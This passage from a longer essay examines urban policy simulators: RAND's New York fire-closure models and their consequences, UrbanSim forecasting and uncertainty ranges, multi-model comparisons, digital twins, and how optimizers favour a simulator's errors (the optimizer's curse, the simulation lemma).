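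The best place to close a company also depends on what the city wants. If the second district has ten fires for every one in the quiet district, a morning closure there adds a total of 24 seconds over ten trips, compared with 5.9 seconds for the one trip in the quiet district. A city that wants the lowest total travel time would therefore close the quiet district's company, but one that wants equal travel times would close a company where engines already arrive sooner, which in the morning is the second district. Kenneth Rider's allocation model, described in *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1976), let officials choose a compromise between these aims by setting a single number. One value of that number closely reproduced the city's existing allocation, which shows what compromise the fire department had been making but not whether it was a good one.

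Another program, the siting model, estimated travel times from a proposed set of stations to every alarm box in an area. According to Walker, the department relied mainly on the square-root rule when it disbanded six companies and moved seven in 1972. It used Rider's model in December 1974 and June 1975 to decide which regions should lose companies. Green and Kolesar write that the siting model was central to later closures.

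### What response time left out

The analysts knew that response time was a stand-in for deaths and damage. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) had discussed such proxies. A 1975 paper by members of the project presumed that faster arrival would reduce losses, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted in Thomson, 2012, *Fire Department Performance Management*). Without that magnitude, nobody could estimate how many more homes the district would lose each year if response took 8.7 seconds longer.

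A second of delay probably does more harm in a crowded tenement than in a brick office building, so travel time alone could rank closures incorrectly. The analysts partly accounted for this by making each region's relative hazard an input to the allocation model, and the department compared response times among regions of similar hazard. Within a hazard class, though, the models still scored closures by travel time. That score ignored crew size, so the city's later cut in engine crews from five firefighters to four would not have changed it.

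Walker lists among the simulation's main assumptions that a fire needed the same amount of work however long the companies took to reach it. Suppose instead that, in the evening example, late arrival lets fires grow, so that each takes 10 per cent more work after the closure. The number of busy companies rises from 6 to 6.6, which leaves 2.4 of the remaining 9 free. The average trip then takes 111 seconds, and the closure adds 16 seconds instead of 9. The formula can represent this if somebody enters the higher workload, but an analyst who assumes that delay does not affect the work has no reason to enter it.

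The simulation took the number of alarms as an input, so a closure could not change it. But if a closure lets a fire gut one building, the landlord next door may stop making repairs, and the families who lose their homes may crowd into nearby apartments. If this happens, the closure increases the next year's alarms, and a simulation run on the previous year's alarms will miss the increase.

Thomson's main objection is that when money ran out, short response times made the districts with the most fires look like the best places to cut. Response times there were short because the city had put new companies in those districts in times of growth, so a short response time was partly a sign of how dangerous a district was. Thomson counts 27 of 35 closures in the 1970s as falling in the areas with the greatest need for protection. This is close to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good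 measure once it becomes a target.

### The closures and the fires that followed

Counts of the closures differ. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. *A Synergism of Plagues* (Wallace 1988) puts the number at about 50 between 1972 and 1976, including companies the city moved away from areas with many fires. Thomson's figure of 35 comes from earlier work by Rodrick Wallace and Deborah Wallace, who had obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures. The fire department's staff also fell from 14,700 to 10,200 between 1970 and 1976, and the department began sending four companies to a new fire instead of five.

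Fires got worse over the same years. Between 1972 and 1976, the time engine companies spent working at building fires rose from 44,000 to 63,000 hours, with most of the increase in places that already had many fires, such as the South Bronx and Brownsville. After a lag, extra alarms, which firefighters call in when a fire is too much for the companies already there, also rose relative to the number of building fires. Wallace considers this a sign that the department was losing its ability to control fires once they had started.

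The Wallaces argue that the closures caused much of this. In their account, fire and abandonment spread from block to block like a disease, and good fire service works like a vaccine. The city had opened about 20 fire companies in the worst districts between 1968 and 1972, and Wallace's index of fire damage levelled off. After the cuts, the index rose to a peak and then fell. Wallace argues that it fell because the fires had consumed the most overcrowded housing.

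The levelling off is the better evidence, because it suggests that adding companies helped, not just that fires rose after the city removed them. The later fall is weaker evidence, because continued high damage would have supported the theory too. Wallace also found a strong correlation (0.86) across Bronx school districts between the hours engines spent fighting fires in occupied buildings and the number of pupils who transferred out. This is good evidence that fires drove families away, but not that closures caused the fires.

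Joe Flood's book *The Fires* (2010) brought the argument to a wider public. In its description of the book, Penguin Random House says fires displaced more than 600,000 people, "all thanks to" the withdrawal of fire protection based on RAND's models. BookBrowse puts the number of deaths at more than 2,000. Both totals cover a decade of fires, including some that would have happened without the closures. Alarms had almost doubled before the first closures in 1972.

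### Abandonment, arson and the analysts' reply

Landlords were abandoning buildings in the poorest parts of New York by 1969. Wallace cites Michael Dear's work in Philadelphia and John Odland's in Indianapolis, which found that abandonment spreads from one building to its neighbours. Both worked independently of the New York dispute, so their findings support the Wallaces' mechanism. The findings also weaken the claim that the closures set off the spread, because abandonment was spreading in cities that New York's closures did not affect. Overcrowding mattered as well, because it means more cooking, rubbish and strain on old wiring in each building. In 1972 and 1973, fire engines in the Bronx's more crowded districts had proportionately more work.

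Many people blamed arson for the fires. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, used data from the RAND institute when he wrote in a 1970 memo that a great many fires in poor black districts were "more or less deliberately set." Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, object that the alarm counts behind the memo included false alarms, burning rubbish and emergencies with no fire, and that proven arson was always a small share of building fires. The first objection is sound, but the second is less decisive because investigators cannot establish the cause of every fire, so proven cases are a minimum. Green and Kolesar mention owners who burned their own premises for the insurance money during the downturn.

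To separate these causes, a researcher could compare fires before and after the cuts in districts that were equally crowded, poor and prone to abandonment, only some of which lost a fire company. Citywide totals can't separate the causes, and simply comparing districts that lost companies with all the others would mislead, because the city made many of its cuts where fires were already common.

In 1980 the Wallaces questioned the project team's responsibility and competence in the profession's own journal, in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*. Jan Chaiken and colleagues replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were repeating allegations more than three years old, in answer to a paper that barely mentioned New York. Thomson lists among the Wallaces' charges that the analysts had checked their formulas only against their own simulation. That seems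 to be wrong, because Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, used measurements as well as simulated data and theory. But those measurements tested how far engines travel, and the Wallaces were mainly worried about what happens to a neighbourhood when fewer engines come.

Green and Kolesar defend the models by pointing to the city's budget. By 1974 the city was in a severe financial crisis and the mayor's office was asking for closures, so the analysts looked for the ones that would do least harm to fire protection. If the city was going to close companies anyway, the effect of the models is the difference between the closures analysts recommended using them and those officials would have chosen without them. The Wallaces' figures measure the effect of the whole policy, because they compare the closures with no closures.

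This defence is strong for the mid-1970s and weaker for 1972, when budget pressure was growing but the fiscal crisis of 1975 had not begun. Wallace says most of the cuts came well before that crisis. The models may also have made closures easier. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued, and Green and Kolesar write that the strong analytic basis of the decisions helped defeat the lawsuits. A model can therefore affect how many fire companies a city closes even when its builders mean only to advise on which ones.

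The Wallaces also claim that the city meant to empty these districts. Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, did argue in 1976 for "planned shrinkage", under which the city would speed up population loss in failing neighbourhoods and then concentrate its service cuts there. But he made that proposal four years after the first closures, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials intended in 1972.

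### Faults in the model, the data and the decisions

The clearest fault in the models themselves was the siting model's assumption that every company is in its station when an alarm comes in. Walker thought this reasonable where the average company was free at least 90 per cent of the time. A company that answered 8,000 alarms a year could have met that standard only by finishing each one in under seven minutes. New York's average company may have met it, but the busiest companies worked in the districts where closures were most dangerous. Denver's planners faced the same problem when a similar model suggested that the city could manage with 39 companies instead of 44. Before taking the plan to the mayor, they ran the full simulation, which accounted for busy companies.

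The models also left out geographic barriers. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx*, which draws on Flood, reports that estimates of how long a Harlem company would take to reach the South Bronx did not account for the river between them. Walker confirms that the square-root rule ignored major barriers to travel, and recommends it only for rough estimates over a wide area.

The most serious gap in the data was the effect of delay on losses. The analysts had measured engine travel times to a fraction of a minute, but had no comparable estimate of how many more lives or homes are lost with each minute of delay. The simulation could not have produced one. That would have required records of the damage at similar fires that companies reached sooner and later. Without such an estimate, the most carefully tested part of the work covered only travel.

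Officials made the remaining choices. The analysts had found that the city kept the same number of companies on duty day and night although fires peaked in the evening, and they proposed several ways to match crews to demand. In the example, this would have helped most in the evening, when six of the ten companies were busy. The firefighters' union defeated all of the proposals. Closures went ahead, and Green and Kolesar acknowledge that some of the considerations behind them were "overtly political." Segregation by Design goes further, saying that officials used RAND's report to justify closures in the Bronx and Harlem and ignored it where it recommended closures in richer areas. The site relies on Flood, so its claim deserves some caution, but nothing in the models would have prevented such selective use. In Trenton, New Jersey, a city analyst used the siting model to find arrangements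 that were more politically acceptable than those in the project's own study, and Walker reported this as a success.

The siting model was still in use in 2003, when Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six firehouses. The fire commissioner told the City Council that three months of data had confirmed the prediction that protection would not materially deteriorate. When Green and Kolesar visited the department, they found that the program could no longer weight response times by how often fires occurred, and that nobody there understood the old code well enough to fix it. Unless an analyst corrected the result by hand, an alarm box with one fire a year counted as much as a box with fifty.

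## UrbanSim and the models that followed

The New York fire models lasted partly because each did one job, but a few models of whole cities have lasted too. The best known is UrbanSim, which researchers at the University of Washington built and planning agencies in the United States and Europe have used. It is a better test of Lee's verdict than the abandoned models, because its builders simulated a real city from a past date and measured how far the results were from what happened.

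### How UrbanSim simulates a year

UrbanSim tracks individual households and jobs, along with buildings, on a grid of cells 150 metres square. *Assessing uncertainty in urban simulations using Bayesian melding* (Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell, 2007) describes a version that runs nine small models in a fixed order for each simulated year.

1. An accessibility model scores each place by how easily people there can reach various activities, using travel times from a separate transport model.
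2. Two transition models create or remove households and jobs until the region matches totals that the user supplies.
3. Two mobility models draw at random the households and jobs that will move that year, at rates taken from a census survey and business records.
4. Two location models find a place for every newcomer and mover.
5. A price model recalculates the value of land in each cell as its surroundings change.
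6. A development model determines what developers build, and where.

Suppose a town has 1,000 households, the user expects 1,020 next year, and a tenth of households move each year. The program creates 20 households, randomly selects about 100 existing ones to move, and has to place all of them. It uses the same kind of formula as in the two-zone road example to calculate the probability that a household chooses each location. If three locations score 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 58, 21 and 21 per cent. The program then picks a location at random according to these probabilities.

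UrbanSim represents a new road through the transport model. Shorter trips make a district more accessible, so more movers choose it. The price model revises the district's land values, developers respond by building, and movers can take the new homes the following year. Lowry's program repeated its calculations until the pattern settled, without dating the changes. UrbanSim can show a city that is still adjusting, as most real cities are.

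This design addresses some of Lee's objections. Each component describes a decision, such as a family choosing a home, so a planner can compare the equation with the behaviour it stands for. EMPIRIC's equation for a district's share of shop jobs described no such decision. Modellers can also estimate each component separately from records of actual choices, instead of adjusting everything at once until the results for the whole city look right.

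UrbanSim's remaining problems were similar to those Lee had described. The version that Ševčíková and colleagues tested had 1,092 input parameters, 615 of them in the development model. Some of its starting data came from property tax records, which have many gaps because assessors have little reason to record details of untaxed public buildings.

Because the user fixes the regional totals in advance, UrbanSim also can't forecast whether a policy creates growth, only where growth goes. If a railway would attract a firm from another state, the model can only show the district near the station gaining jobs at the expense of other districts. Forrester's model had the opposite defect, because its city could draw people from an unlimited outside world without affecting that world.

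### Forecasting Eugene-Springfield from 1980

The Washington researchers tested UrbanSim on Eugene-Springfield, Oregon. They started the model with detailed data for 1980, ran it forward 20 years, and compared the simulated number of households in each zone with the actual numbers for 1994 and 2000. They did this with 100 sets of plausible inputs. For 1994, the correlation between simulated and actual numbers was 0.93 for the set that fitted best and 0.84 for the one that fitted worst.

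Correlation makes a forecast like this look more accurate than it is, because large zones tend to stay large. Suppose a city has five districts with 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 households, and 14 years later those districts have 110, 230, 290, 520 and 600. A forecast of no change has a correlation of 0.98 with the outcome, although it misses all the growth. Ševčíková and colleagues did not report how a no-change forecast would have scored in Eugene-Springfield, so the 0.93 does not show how much UrbanSim itself contributed.

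The researchers measured errors in the square roots of the household counts, which makes errors in large and small zones comparable. In an average run, the typical error for 1994 was about 3.9 on that scale. A forecast of 400 households has a square root of 20, so one typical error in either direction gives a range of about 260 to 570 households. UrbanSim's cells are much smaller than these zones, so a map of its output shows far more detail than the model can get right.

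The test was also easier than a real forecast because the researchers, for illustration, centred the regional totals on the actual figures for 2000, which a planner in 1980 could not have known. A 1978 forecast had put the area's population in 2000 at 379,500, but the actual number was 322,977. Anyone relying on that forecast would have had to find homes for about 56,500 too many people.

### Putting a probability range on a forecast

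Ševčíková and colleagues worried that planners were getting single numbers with no indication of how far to trust them. They cite a study of transport projects costing $59 billion in total, in which forecasters overestimated ridership on nine out of ten public transport projects, by 106 per cent on average.

UrbanSim uses random numbers, so its results vary from run to run, but in Eugene-Springfield this variation greatly understated the error in its forecasts. The range that contained 90 per cent of the results from many runs included the actual number of households in 2000 in only 102 of 265 zones, or 38 per cent. Changing only the random numbers typically moved a forecast of 400 households by about 11, while the typical error was around 150.

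The researchers' alternative, Bayesian melding, uses data from a past year to estimate how wrong the model tends to be. The method had five steps in this test.

1. The researchers drew 100 sets of inputs from probability distributions that reflected how uncertain each input was.
2. They ran the model from 1980 twice with each set.
3. They weighted each set by how probable the actual household counts for 1994 would be if that set were right.
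4. They measured the model's average bias and the spread of its errors in 1994, and multiplied the bias and the variance (the square of the spread) by 20/14, because the forecast for 2000 covered 20 years instead of 14.
5. They combined the weighted forecasts with these errors to get a probability distribution for each zone in 2000.

The resulting 90 per cent ranges contained the actual number in 234 of the 265 zones, or 88 per cent. A larger experiment, with 1,000 sets of inputs and three runs of each, gave 89 per cent. This is an achievement because the researchers had not used the zones' household counts for 2000 in the calculation, although the regional totals drew on figures for that year.

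Most of the improvement came from the errors measured in 1994. With 265 zones, the weighting formula gives one set of inputs nearly four times as much weight as another if its average squared error is 1 per cent lower. One of the 100 sets therefore received 81 per cent of the weight, and differences between the sets contributed little to the final ranges. The formula treats each zone's error as independent, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. If neighbouring zones tend to be wrong together, the 1994 data contain less information than the formula assumes, and the weights are too uneven.

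A poor model can still have good coverage, because someone could forecast no change, measure the errors between 1980 and 1994, and widen the ranges until they contained about 90 per cent of the outcomes. The width of the ranges therefore matters as much as their coverage. For the 49 zones within ten minutes of the city centre, the 90 per cent range was 10,564 to 16,712 households, and the actual number was 13,644. For the three zones within eight minutes, the range was 288 to 1,155, and the actual number was 649. An official could use the first range to plan a bus service, but the second is too wide for deciding the size of a primary school.

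These ranges are for the level of an outcome, not the effect of an intervention. Suppose UrbanSim forecasts 400 households near a proposed station without the railway and 460 with it. The two ranges would overlap almost completely. The difference of 60 might be more reliable than either forecast if their errors cancel, or quite wrong if the model misjudges how much people value trains. Eugene-Springfield had only one history, so the test could not distinguish between these possibilities.

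### Giving several models the same policies

Bayesian melding covered every source of uncertainty that Ševčíková and colleagues listed except model structure. Running the same policy through several models is one way to see how much that structure matters.

Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory set up a study in 1981 to test models that linked land use with transport, because nobody had done so properly. Nine teams from seven countries took part. Webster and Paulley (1989), in *An International Study to Compare Land-Use/Transport Models and Evaluate Urban Policies*, report that the policies tested included doubling travel costs, making public transport free, building an outer orbital motorway and moving half of the inner area's shop floorspace outwards. The teams compared each policy's predicted results after 20 years with a forecast in which past trends continued. They ran the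 tests on seven of the nine models. Another model could only search for a desirable arrangement of the city and could not make predictions, and the team with the last one lacked the resources.

The models' predictions shared some broad patterns. Changes in travel costs moved jobs more than they moved people. Shops responded most, followed by other services and then by industries that don't serve local residents. The predicted responses differed between models in size and sometimes in direction.

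| Model | Result | Reason in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Amersfoort | People respond strongly to travel costs and speeds | Jobs cannot move, so people do all the adjusting |
| Dortmund | Total population and jobs move little | Many feedback links dampen each change |
| LILT (Leeds) | Jobs respond strongly to travel costs, people hardly at all | Incoming jobs push residents out |
| Osaka | People and jobs move the same way when travel speeds change | They do not compete for land |

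Webster and Paulley could trace these differences to particular mechanisms, which makes their comparison more useful than counting how many models agreed. The comparison also exposed mistakes in the models. The Dortmund model gave odd results when travel costs changed, because of how it represented car ownership. The MEP model left out walking, and its results sometimes showed strange shifts between cars and public transport. Both teams later made corrections.

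At this stage each team had modelled its own city, so a difference between the Leeds and Osaka results could have come from the cities or the models. The teams therefore exchanged models and data for a second phase, in which several models were to run on the same city. The research did not settle which mechanism was right. *Structure of linkages between transport and land use* concludes from it that the models linked transport and land use in many different ways, and that researchers had a poor understanding of how those links behaved over time.

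The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the seven models rested on the same theory and could all be wrong in the same direction. Their most common technique was a generalized version of the gravity formula that planners had used since the 1950s. In a later exercise, *Comparisons from Sacramento Model Test Bed*, three teams all modelled the same Californian region, and researchers compared the results with those of the ordinary travel model that the regional government already used. This benchmark is useful because, if a complicated model and the existing one favour the same policy, the agency may not need the complicated one.

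### One project that stalled and one agency that kept going

Michael Wegener, whose team had built the Dortmund model, later worked on ILUMASS, a European attempt to simulate land use, transport and the environment entirely at the level of individuals. In *Urban Land Use, Transport and Environment Models*, Wagner and Wegener report considerable progress on the separate models and the connections between them. But the project never managed to run the full system on its planned policy scenarios. ILUMASS suffered from the fault Lee had called hypercomprehensiveness, decades after computers had become cheap.

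The Puget Sound Regional Council, the planning agency for greater Seattle, has had more success. *Land use uncertainty in transportation forecast* (Ševčíková and Nichols, 2021) describes how the agency combines UrbanSim with a travel model called SoundCast to forecast 30 or more years ahead. Ševčíková, who had tested UrbanSim at the university, moved to working on the agency's forecasts. She and two colleagues at the agency built Bayesian melding into its published land-use forecast. *Assessing and integrating uncertainty into land-use forecasting*, by Ševčíková, Simonson and Jensen, says that such methods seldom get from universities to the planners and policymakers who use official forecasts.

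Ševčíková and Nichols addressed policy effects more directly than the Eugene-Springfield test had. They carried the uncertainty in land use through to the travel forecasts and compared scenarios. In their forecasts, people near light-rail stations drove less, and passenger numbers rose at certain stations that already had buildings around them. The effects were weaker where there had been less room for development at the start. In many cases, an analyst who compared a single forecast for each scenario would have reached a very different conclusion. The uncertainty ranges still depend on UrbanSim being right about how households respond to a station.

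Other agencies also use land-use models. The Lane Council of Governments, the planning body for Eugene-Springfield, has one that simulates individual parcels, buildings, households and jobs, and its *Land Use Model Documentation* gives 2012 to 2035 as an example of the years covered. In Britain, the transport ministry commissioned a *Review of land-use/transport interaction models* (2024) from a consultancy. *Integrated Transportation and Land Use Models*, from the National Academies Press, reports that American officials said they treat results as "an additional voice at the table" and leave the decision to people. Agencies also reported more confidence in the results because their models showed how transport and land use affect each other. But a model can represent those effects inaccurately, and these agencies had kept their models, so their confidence may not be typical.

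### Lee's faults after forty years

*Forty years after Lee's Requiem* (te Brömmelstroet, Pelzer and Geertman, 2014) asked whether the field had got beyond Lee's "seven sins". UrbanSim's record suggests that it has escaped some of them. The expense has fallen, although in 2007 the several hundred runs that Bayesian melding requires were still a serious burden for a large city. Errors from rounding and approximation are small compared with the others. UrbanSim is no longer gross in Lee's sense, since it follows individual households, but the errors in Eugene-Springfield show that its predictions are less precise than its grid implies. However, it needs more data than earlier models did, and nobody can keep 1,092 parameters in mind when interpreting a result.

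The most important change concerns wrongheadedness, the gap between what people think a model does and what it does. A planner may take a forecast of 680 households near the city centre literally, but a range of 288 to 1,155 makes the uncertainty clear. The range does not improve the model, but it helps the planner see which questions the model cannot answer. Lee's claim that large models had failed at nearly everything was fair in 1973 but is too strong for UrbanSim, which has earned a limited role in forecasting where a region's growth will go. UrbanSim has not yet passed a test of predicting the effects of a new policy.

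### Digital twins and generated cities

Many cities now want a "digital twin", a digital representation that stays connected to the real city through a flow of data. *What is a Digital Twin Anyway?* (Abdelrahman, Macatulad and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 15,000 publications and surveyed 52 experts, found that simulation, AI and two-way data exchange were not yet fully mature in the digital twins of buildings and cities. Its definition of an urban twin requires regularly updated data about places and treats prediction as optional but desirable. Because the name suggests a working simulation, an official who buys a twin may get an excellent map and wrongly assume that it can also forecast.

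Hamburg has chosen to connect many models instead of building a single digital twin. Herzog, Degkwitz and Verma developed the system with the city, which has run it since the beginning of 2025, and describe it in *The Urban Model Platform* (2025). Different organizations host their own models, and open technical standards let officials run them from one place. Previously, the city would typically pay a consultant for a study and receive a PDF. Owning the model would let the city rerun it with other assumptions. One official wanted the platform to state, for each algorithm, "what it is or is not suitable for".

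Herzog and colleagues argue that using several models can reveal what each one misses. That is true if the models make different mistakes, and the international study of the 1980s suggests that a city should check whether they do. Hamburg had only begun to integrate its specialized models when the paper appeared, so there is no record yet of whether the platform leads to better decisions.

Some researchers have taken a bigger shortcut and asked general-purpose AI models to produce the urban data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since surpassed by newer systems, generate tables of urban data. They checked the tables against known regularities, such as larger cities producing more per person. In American metropolitan areas, output grows with population raised to the power 1.126, so doubling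 a city's population raises output per person by about 9 per cent. In the generated data the power was 1.044, which gives about 3 per cent. A prompt with more guidance about real cities lowered the power to 1.013, which gives about 1 per cent.

The generated cities were also too smooth. Their building density fell steadily from the centre to the edge, as textbooks describe. On the way out, density rose again at a median of 19 points in the real cities and zero in the generated ones. Some of those rises are probably suburban centres, where a planner would consider putting an outer railway station.

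Zhang and colleagues then changed one condition at a time, as a planner testing a policy would. The responses were fairly consistent. In 31 of 38 neighbourhood settings, the AI model predicted more pedestrians with each increase in the mix of land uses. But consistency is a weak test, because the rival model that ignored travel time in the two-suburb example would give the same wrong answer every time. The writer Jane Jacobs argued that short blocks make streets lively, and in GPT-4o's tables shorter blocks went with more pedestrians. At 52 real sites in Melbourne, they went with fewer. Fifty-two sites in one city cannot refute Jacobs, and they do not show what would happen if a council broke up a long block, but they do show that GPT-4o's tables followed the familiar theory where the local evidence did not support it.

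## Why an optimizer favours a simulator's mistakes

When an optimizer compares policies in a simulator, an error in a policy's favour helps that policy win. The more policies the optimizer compares, the more likely the winner is to have scored highest because of an error. Simulator exploitation occurs when an optimizer chooses policies that score well because the simulator is wrong about them. It can happen even when the simulator's errors average out to zero.

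### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Suppose a city chooses policy K because it has the highest estimate, and M is the truly best policy. K's estimate is at least as high as M's, and its true value is at most equal to M's. K's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as M's. M's error averages zero because its estimate is unbiased and M is the same policy however the estimates turn out, so K's error averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever the city has some chance of choosing a policy worse than M.

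Suppose that every policy has a true effect of zero and that the simulator's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.

| Policies compared | Average predicted gain of the winner | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 0 |

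If the typical error is 500 jobs, the best of 100 useless policies will appear to create about 1,255 jobs. This exaggeration grows slowly with the number of policies, and is less than twice as large in a search over a billion policies as in a search over 1,000. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives the figures for the largest searches. Zheng and colleagues described comparing billions of tax designs, but similar tax schedules have similar errors, so searching them exaggerates the benefit only as much as a smaller search would.

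Real policies differ in their effects. Suppose the true effects and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The variances add (1 + 4 = 5), so the estimates have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 100 estimates is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which makes its predicted gain 2.51 × 2.24, or 5.6. Only a fifth of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between policies, so on average a fifth of the predicted gain is real.

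| Policies compared | Predicted gain of the winner | Gain it delivers | Gain of the truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

A longer search still helps here. The best of 1,000 policies produces twice the actual gain of the best of 10, although its forecast is less accurate. A city in this position could reasonably adopt the winning policy and ignore its predicted gain.

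Smith and Winkler also calculated how the disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they published a figure of 0.22. After a consultant noticed a problem, they corrected the figure to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because the simulation they had used contained a mistake.

### Unequal errors and shared bias

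The table above assumes that the simulator is equally unreliable about every policy. In practice its errors are usually larger for policies unlike any in its data, so those policies have the best chance of a very high score. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates pulled further. Suppose a familiar policy has a predicted gain of 2 with a typical error of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted gain of 4 with a typical error of 3. If true effects have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first estimate shrinks to 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1 and the second to 4 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.4, so the familiar policy is the better choice.

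The correction works only if the city knows how much policies really differ and how large the simulator's errors are. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, questions where these probabilities would come from and proposes choosing the policy that can withstand the largest error and still give an acceptable result. Suppose policy A has a predicted gain of 5 and a typical error of 2, and policy B has a predicted gain of 3 and a typical error of 0.5. If the city needs a gain of at least 1, A can withstand an error twice its typical size and B one four times its typical size, so B is safer. If the city needs a gain of at least 2.8, A can withstand 1.1 times its typical error and B only 0.4 times, so A is safer. This rule avoids some guesswork about probabilities, but the city still has to know roughly how unreliable each estimate is.

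A simulator's errors for different policies are rarely independent, and the effect depends on which policies share them. If the simulator overrates every policy by the same amount, the ranking stays correct, and Moore and colleagues' advice to trust relative results is sound. When all true effects are zero, a correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the predicted gain of the best of 100 policies, from 2.51 to 1.25.

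A bias shared by only some policies does much more damage. Suppose the simulator overestimates the gain from each of 50 land-clearing policies by 3 and has no bias about 50 others. If none of the 100 has a real effect, the highest predicted gain will average 5.25 among the clearance policies and 2.25 among the others, so the optimizer will almost always choose a clearance policy. Forrester's one-city model had a bias of this kind in favour of clearance. Running such a simulator more times averages out its random variation but doesn't reduce the bias.

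*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes the simple safeguard of choosing a policy with one set of estimates and forecasting its gain with another. The forecast is unbiased if the second set is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first set's. A second run of the same simulator does not meet these conditions, but a field trial might, as might a second simulator that other people built from other data.

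### Errors that add up over time

Most urban policies take years to work. A simulator predicts next year's city from this year's, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the year after. The simulation lemma, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, gives an upper bound on how far a policy's simulated score can be from its true score.

Suppose the city earns between 0 and 1 point at each step, and points count for γ times as much with each step of delay, where γ is slightly below 1. The score then depends mainly on the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, which researchers call the effective horizon. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state. If the simulator awards points correctly, its error in scoring any policy is at most γδ/(1 − γ)². Making the horizon ten times as long raises this limit about 100-fold,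 or about tenfold relative to the highest possible score.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this formula sets the limit too high over long horizons, because it lets the simulator misplace more than 100 per cent of the probability. They calculated the limit from the probability that the simulator and the world still agree, which falls by at most a fraction δ at each step. Their limit is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), and they proved that no lower one is possible. For a simulator that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, the limits are as follows.

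| Effective horizon (steps) | Original limit, as share of highest possible score | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 999% | 91% |

A simulator that is 99 per cent right about each month could therefore misjudge a policy by half the possible score over about eight years. Optimizing can make this worse, because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from adopting the policy that scores highest in the simulator can be up to twice the error in scoring a single policy.

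These are worst cases, and most simulators will do better. But δ is the largest error in any situation under any action, and historical data cover only the situations that past policies produced. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with an additional term that grows as the new policy departs from the one that generated the data, so the term matters most when a city wants to try something new.

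*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether an imperfect simulator can still rank policies correctly. It calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real world. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, as tax rates can, every imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same score. This holds even if the optimizer considers only policies close to the best. The theorem does not show that the misranked policies differ by much, or that an optimizer will find them.

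The paper therefore also calculates a safe horizon, within which the simulator's ranking of two policies cannot be badly wrong. If a city will accept a mistaken ranking as long as the two policies differ by no more than 1 point, either in the simulator or in the world, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 1 per cent and 101 steps when δ is 0.01 per cent. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a simulator 100 times as accurate.

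A planner with a poor simulator may thus do better by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), using 1,000 small random decision problems, each with ten situations and two possible actions. They estimated a model of each problem from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour, planned in the model with various horizons, and scored each plan in the true problem over an effective horizon of 100 steps. An intermediate horizon often did best, and the best horizon grew longer with more data.

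The explanation resembles the optimizer's curse. If a planner considers only the immediate reward, the same policy is best whatever the rules of the problem are. If it looks far enough ahead, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best under some set of rules, so errors in the estimated rules can make many more policies wrongly appear best.

Shortening an optimizer's planning horizon does more harm in a city than in a laboratory. New housing in Forrester's model took decades to decay, and pollution in World3 took 20 years to have its effect. An optimizer that looked only five years ahead would miss both, and would favour policies with early gains and later harms.

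### Planning inside a learned simulator

Researchers have observed these errors in learned simulators, often called world models. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes agents that pass through walls in a simulated maze. Its models of small mazes were each trained on 500 observed moves, and for a ten-by-ten maze about 88 per cent of the predictions were correct. Someone wandering at random would gain little from the other 12 per cent, but a planner searching for the shortest route benefits from any error that opens a gap in a wall. An error that adds a false wall makes a route look worse, so the planner avoids that route and the mistake goes undetected.

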